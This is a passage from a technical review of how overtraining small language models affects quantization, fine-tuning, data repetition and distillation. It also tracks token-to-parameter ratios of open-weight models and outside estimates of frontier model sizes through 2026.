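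The team also reran part of Kumar's experiment. With the original cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually through most of the run, quantization error again rose with the amount of data. With a constant rate followed by a short decline, the error rose more slowly at 70 million parameters and not at all at 160 million. Kumar's team had tested the schedule's effect by switching from a cosine to a straight-line decline, and the error still rose. But a straight-line decline also lowers the rate throughout training, so that test could not separate the two explanations.

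Together, the results indicate that the learning-rate schedule contributes more to quantization error than the amount of data does at the scales tested, although data still has some effect in the smallest models. This is encouraging for overtraining because a developer can change the schedule without reducing the training data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that a higher peak learning rate reduced quantization error with no apparent increase in loss. Averaging the parameters from several points in a constant-rate run also helped. When rounded to three bits, the averaged model beat models trained with the usual declining learning rate.

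### Are overtrained models harder to fine-tune?

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, for example to make it follow instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the training of OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. It also scored about 2% lower on the ARC science questions, level with a 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so a poorly chosen learning rate does not explain the drop.

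Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining and trace it to the model's growing sensitivity to parameter changes. In models with 15 million to 90 million parameters, adding random noise of a fixed size to the parameters did more damage the longer the model had been pretrained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. A lower rate preserves the model's existing abilities but can keep it from learning the new task well. Even with the best rate for each task, small models that had been pretrained for too long were worse at predicting ordinary web text after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks.

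The harm appeared in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no such harm up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter. If the harm depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, the larger model would have needed more than 17 trillion tokens to show it.

The learning rate may also contribute to this problem. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) links forgetting to sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move. In a valley with curvature λ, a training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. Training settles only if λ is below 2/η, because above that each step overshoots by more than the last. A lower learning rate therefore lets a model settle in a sharper valley, where later parameter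 changes do more damage. In SmolLM3, both sharpness and forgetting rose suddenly when the learning rate began to fall, after trillions of tokens at a constant rate.

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is partly correlational, and most of their models have 1 to 3 billion parameters. The learning-rate schedule may not explain all of the fragility. In Springer's small-scale experiments, every model's learning rate fell to zero, yet those trained on more tokens were still more fragile. Repeating these experiments with a constant rate and a short final decline, as Catalan-Tatjer's team did for quantization, would help to show how much the schedule explains. Rofin's team recommends the lowest fine-tuning rate at which the model still learns the new task, and a shorter or milder decline in the learning rate during the original training.

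In tests by Roberts and colleagues, small, overtrained models still outperformed larger compute-optimal ones after fine-tuning. On SciQ, a set of science questions, an 84-million-parameter overtrained model solved 66.8% after training on the answers alone, while a 347-million-parameter compute-optimal model solved 57.6%. The smaller model had more attempts, however, because Roberts and colleagues gave both models the same inference compute. They also tested each model on the task it had just learned, so their result does not rule out the loss of other abilities that Springer's team observed.

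### When the text runs out

At a fixed token-to-parameter ratio, the data needed grows in proportion to model size, and training compute grows with the square of model size. Meta could collect the 15 trillion tokens needed to train Llama 3 8B at 1,875 tokens per parameter. A 405-billion-parameter model at the same ratio would need about 760 trillion tokens and 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP of training compute, some 2,600 times as much compute as the 8B model.

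A developer without enough text can train on the same text several times. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured what repetition is worth in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using models with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. The first repeats are worth almost as much as new text, and the value of each additional repeat shrinks exponentially. The formula has a matching correction for models too large for their unique data, but overtrained models are small relative to their data, so only the data term matters here.

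| Passes over the text | Effective data (multiples of unique text) | Average value compared with new text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 98% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 83% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 66% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 38% |
| No limit | 16.4 | — |

Four passes over the same text are therefore almost as good as four times as much unique text, which makes heavy overtraining easier for small models. But repetition is not enough for a 405-billion-parameter model. With 15 trillion unique tokens, reaching 760 trillion would take about 51 passes, equivalent to only 237 trillion tokens of new text. Even endless repetition would be equivalent to no more than 246 trillion.

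When compute is plentiful and text is scarce, training a single small model may not be the best use of the compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues fixed the data at 200 million tokens and looked for the lowest loss that any amount of compute could reach. Adding parameters and passes over the data eventually led to overfitting. Larger models kept improving when the team raised weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation, to about 30 times its usual strength. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further, and the full recipe matched the baseline with about a fifth of the data. Running a group of models takes a lot of compute, but the team distilled one group into a single model an eighth of its size that kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. The experiments used far less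 text than commercial models are trained on, so the forecast that the gains persist at larger scales is an extrapolation.

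## How far have released models gone, and did frontier models shrink?

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually publish how many tokens they trained on, so the ratio of training tokens to parameters is easy to calculate. Epoch AI and Tramel, who keeps an online tracker of such models, collected most of the token counts below from the developers' reports.

| Model | Year | Active / total parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
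|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 65B | 1.4T | 22 | 22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7B | 2T | 286 | 286 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70B | 2T | 29 | 29 |
| Qwen-72B | 2023 | 72B | 3T | 42 | 42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8B | 15T | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70B | 15T | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405B | 15.6T | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 72B | 18T | 250 | 250 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37B / 671B | 14.8T | 400 | 22 |
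| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 22B / 235B | 36T | 1,636 | 153 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32B / 1T | 15.5T | 484 | 16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 32B / 1T | 30.5T | 953 | 31 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 40B / 744B | 28.5T | 713 | 38 |

The ratio of training tokens to parameters rose quickly among models of similar size. Meta's models of about 70 billion parameters went from 22 tokens per parameter to 214 in fourteen months, and Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter models went from 42 to 250 in ten months.

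Comparisons between sizes are less informative, because many developers build one dataset and train a whole family of models on it. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 405B were trained on almost the same amount of text, yet their ratios are 1,875 and 39 tokens per parameter. Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens, or 1,125 per parameter for the 32-billion-parameter model and 60,000 for the 0.6-billion-parameter one. Probably no one calculated that 60,000 was the best ratio. Training the smallest model took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 2% of what the 32B model needed, so there was little reason to stop early. The corrected Chinchilla formula, extrapolated far beyond the data it was fitted to, suggests that the smallest model's loss would have been only 0.03 higher with a tenth of the text. Google instead varies the amount of data with model size. It trained the 1-billion-parameter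 Gemma 3 model on 2 trillion tokens and the 27-billion-parameter one on 14 trillion, or 2,000 and 519 tokens per parameter.

For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3 has 400 training tokens per active parameter, which looks heavily overtrained, but only 22 per total parameter, which looks almost exactly Chinchilla-optimal. Active parameters are the better basis for training compute, but the Chinchilla optimum of 20 tokens per parameter is then the wrong comparison. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Vladimir Nesov, 2026) uses published experiments to estimate the optimum for sparse models. It starts from about 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, a figure from Meta's own tests, by which Llama 3.1 405B was hardly overtrained. The optimum is about three times as high (120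 tokens per active parameter) when a model has eight total parameters for each active one, and six times as high (240) when it has thirty. By this estimate, Kimi K2, at 484 tokens per active parameter, was trained on about twice the optimal amount of data, whereas a comparison with 20 would make it 24 times.

The best-known trend in the field is the growth in training tokens per active parameter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to August 2025, with recent models at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Part of that growth comes from the switch to sparse models. Two such models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were trained on no more tokens per total parameter than the first LLaMA 65B.

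The few later models are close to the trend. If the ratio had grown at the same rate from Kimi K2's level in July 2025, it would have reached about 850 tokens per active parameter in January 2026 and 940 in February. Kimi K2.5 reached 953 in January, although about half of its data was a mixture of images and text, and GLM-5 reached 713 in February. But the ratio varies widely between models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, with 3.5 billion active parameters, has about 7,100, while OLMo 3 32B, a dense model from late 2025, has 188.

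### Distillation as a cheaper route

A developer can also distill a small model from a larger one. The small model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that the larger model (the teacher) assigns to every possible next token, whereas in ordinary training it learns only from the token that came next. This gives the student more information about each position in the text, so it may need fewer tokens.

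In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured when distillation is worthwhile. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In one set of runs, they distilled six teachers, each trained at about 20 tokens per parameter, into students of many sizes at several compute budgets. In another, they kept the students fixed and varied the teachers' size and training data. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, to separate the teacher's effect from that of ordinary training.

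The teacher's size and training data turned out to matter only through its loss, L_T. The fitted law for the student's loss has the form

L_S = L_T + g·(A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

where N_S is the student's size and D_S the number of tokens used for distillation. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss the student would have reached without a teacher. As the teacher improves, L_T falls but the student finds the teacher harder to imitate, so g rises. Beyond some point, a better teacher produces a worse student, an effect that researchers call the capacity gap.

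Whether distillation saves compute depends on what the developer has to pay for. With the usual approximations, the full bill is

6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

The terms cover training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher on D_T tokens. Even if a 7-billion-parameter teacher already exists, training a 1-billion-parameter student takes 6 billion FLOP per token for the student and 14 billion for the teacher. The total is more than three times the compute of training the student without a teacher.

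Busbridge and colleagues find that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as serving customers or teaching several students. The student's training must also stay below a threshold in tokens or compute, which rises with the student's size. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training always gives a lower loss for the same total compute. Given enough data, ordinary training catches up with distillation even when the teacher's compute isn't counted. Distillation therefore moves a small model towards its lowest possible loss faster but doesn't lower that limit.

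The teacher has to process every token the student trains on, so its heavy inference load favours a small model, just as heavy demand from users does. When Busbridge's team counted all the compute, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student, and at higher compute budgets overtraining the teacher worked better than enlarging it.

Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's AFM among the families in which distillation beat ordinary pretraining, though they also cite a 2024 experiment with the opposite result. Developers often combine distillation with overtraining. Google distilled the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or 1,000 per parameter. That run was about four times as long as the longest in the Busbridge study, so the crossover at such lengths is an extrapolation. The study also leaves out a looser form of distillation,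 in which a larger model writes or rewrites the training text. Nvidia used a Qwen3 model to rephrase web pages for Nemotron 3 Nano, and synthetic text made up 40% of the data for Microsoft's Phi-4.

### The shrinking of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their main models, so outsiders can only estimate them. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, argued that these models had shrunk nearly tenfold since GPT-4. He assumed GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, a widely repeated rumour that OpenAI has not confirmed. He estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

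Erdil estimated model sizes from speed and price, since larger models are slower and cost more to run. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o ran at 100 to 150 tokens a second, compared with at most 55 for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil compared these figures with a model of what Nvidia's H200 chips could do at $3 an hour and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, give or take a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at about 60 tokens a second and cost $15 per million output tokens. A very efficient provider might barely have broken even serving GPT-4 at that speed and price, so the lower size estimate for Sonnet assumes that Anthropic charged a substantial markup.

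Open-weight models made the claim that frontier models shrank more convincing. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, both beat the original GPT-4 on a broad index of benchmarks, so a much smaller model could clearly reach that quality.

Erdil gave four causes:

- Demand for AI products jumped after GPT-4, which made inference a large share of costs and pushed labs towards overtraining and distillation.
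- Labs moved from the 2020 scaling laws, which had favoured much larger models with less data, to the Chinchilla laws.
- Reasoning models write many hidden tokens for each one a user sees, so fast, cheap generation became more valuable.
- Labs began to pay for synthetic training text, which let them spend more compute on each training token without enlarging the model.

Nesov's analysis adds a hardware limit. He assumes that half of a system's memory holds parameters at four bits each, and that a provider can spread a model over only a few servers before generation becomes too slow. Two servers with eight H100 chips each then have room for about 1.3 trillion parameters. For a 2024 model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the compute-optimal size would have been 530 billion active and 4.2 trillion total parameters, so a lab with that budget had to train a much smaller model or accept a slow and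 expensive product. This would explain why models shrank so sharply and why they might grow again once Nvidia's larger systems arrived.

Erdil also expected frontier models to start growing again, because the change of scaling law could happen only once and he doubted that inference demand would keep growing as fast as it had. He put an 80% chance on most next-generation models, due in early 2025, having more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance on sizes then growing less than tenfold over three years.

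No lab has published the numbers needed to settle the 80% forecast. Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4, from 2025, has about 3 trillion total parameters, which would make it larger than GPT-4. He also thinks OpenAI kept building on the GPT-4o base model as late as GPT-5.1, which would make GPT-5.1 much smaller than GPT-4.

### What is known about sizes in 2026

Open-weight models have grown in total size. Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters, DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. But the number of active parameters, those used for each token, has fallen. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about an eighth as many active parameters as the dense Llama 3.1 405B from 2024.

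One way to estimate the size of a closed model is to measure how much it knows. A parameter can store only about two to four bits of factual knowledge, so a model that recalls more obscure facts must have more parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, on topics such as the founding years of little-known institutions and the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists. He fitted a line between the scores of open-weight models and the logarithm of their size, then used it to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. Total parameter count predicted knowledge better than active parameter count.

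The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion. Two outside researchers reran the code and got about 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5. They found that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that Li's code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Small models guess wrongly more often, so this raised their scores more and flattened the fitted line between model size and score. With the flatter line, a score ten points higher implied a model 4.8 times as large, compared with 2.3 times after the correction. The researchers regard their figure as a sign of how fragile the method is, not as GPT-5.5's true size.

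Li's revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes some of the doubtful questions and replaces the single figures with ranges of about a factor of three either way. Its findings on small models may be more useful. Among open-weight models of a given size, recall of rare facts has not measurably improved over time, even though reasoning scores have risen sharply. Longer training seems to make a small model more skilled without greatly increasing how many obscure facts it can store.

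Other estimates rely on prices and hardware. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Anthropic's Mythos might be about five times larger than earlier models because it cost about five times as much. That inference is weak because Mythos 5 later sold for only twice the price of Opus 4.6. Nesov guesses that Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion active and 10 trillion total parameters, based on the computing power Anthropic probably had and the memory of current systems. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* used similar reasoning to guess 6 to 7 trillion for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. Free Press Journal's *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model* cites industry estimates from the Financial Times of around 8 trillion for Mythos 5 and about 5 trillion for its more widely available sibling, Fable 5. Anthropic has not confirmed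 any of these numbers.

The firmest evidence came from Anthropic itself. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). An earlier hint came from Willison (2025), who relayed a note in which Anthropic denied that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a 10^26 FLOP model.

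For a given token-to-parameter ratio M, a compute limit of C limits a model to √(C/6M) active parameters. At 10^26 FLOP, the limit is about 0.9 trillion at 20 tokens per parameter, 0.5 trillion at 60 and 0.3 trillion at 200. The true limits are lower, because the disclosed compute includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Compute does not limit total parameters in this way. A model with 0.3 trillion active parameters would have 2.4 trillion in total if the ratio of total to active parameters were eight to one, and 9 trillion if it were thirty to one, so we cannot use the disclosed figure to choose between the rival estimates of total size.

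It did force Nesov to change his figures. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which would have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, he lowered these to about 450 billion and 60 tokens, or roughly 7 × 10^25 FLOP. To keep his estimated serving costs in line with Anthropic's reported profit margins, he also had to assume that its chips run less efficiently, at perhaps 40% of their peak instead of 60% to 70%. A small model served inefficiently can cost as much as a larger one served well, so price alone is weak evidence of size.

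Anthropic's disclosure covers most of its 2026 models, but Nesov points out that Mythos and Fable may be exceptions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, had speculated that Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP. If Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion active parameters, training it within 10^26 FLOP would have allowed only about 10 tokens per parameter, which would make it undertrained by any usual standard.

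Nesov also argues that labs have little reason to keep their largest models small. Inactive parameters add little to the cost of a token as long as they fit in memory. The stored context accounts for most of the cost of output, and he estimates that it grows only with the square root of the number of active parameters, so six times as many active parameters would need about 2.4 times as much context memory per token. He estimates that Anthropic keeps 88% to 89% of what it charges for Mythos 5 after paying for the chips. Overtrained and distilled models would still have a place in the cheaper tiers.

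Even at half the chip efficiency he assumed, the margin would be about three quarters, so the claim that very large models can be profitable is fairly robust. But a smaller model of the same quality, trained for longer, would earn a higher margin and free up chips for other users, so a high margin does not show that the size was the best choice. The case for the largest models is strongest where no affordable amount of extra training would make a smaller model as good.

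Some labs appear to be pursuing larger models. The Financial Times reported in August 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that ByteDance was pretraining a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, more than three times the size of Kimi K3. The newspaper could not verify the details, and ByteDance could still change the parameter count before training ends.
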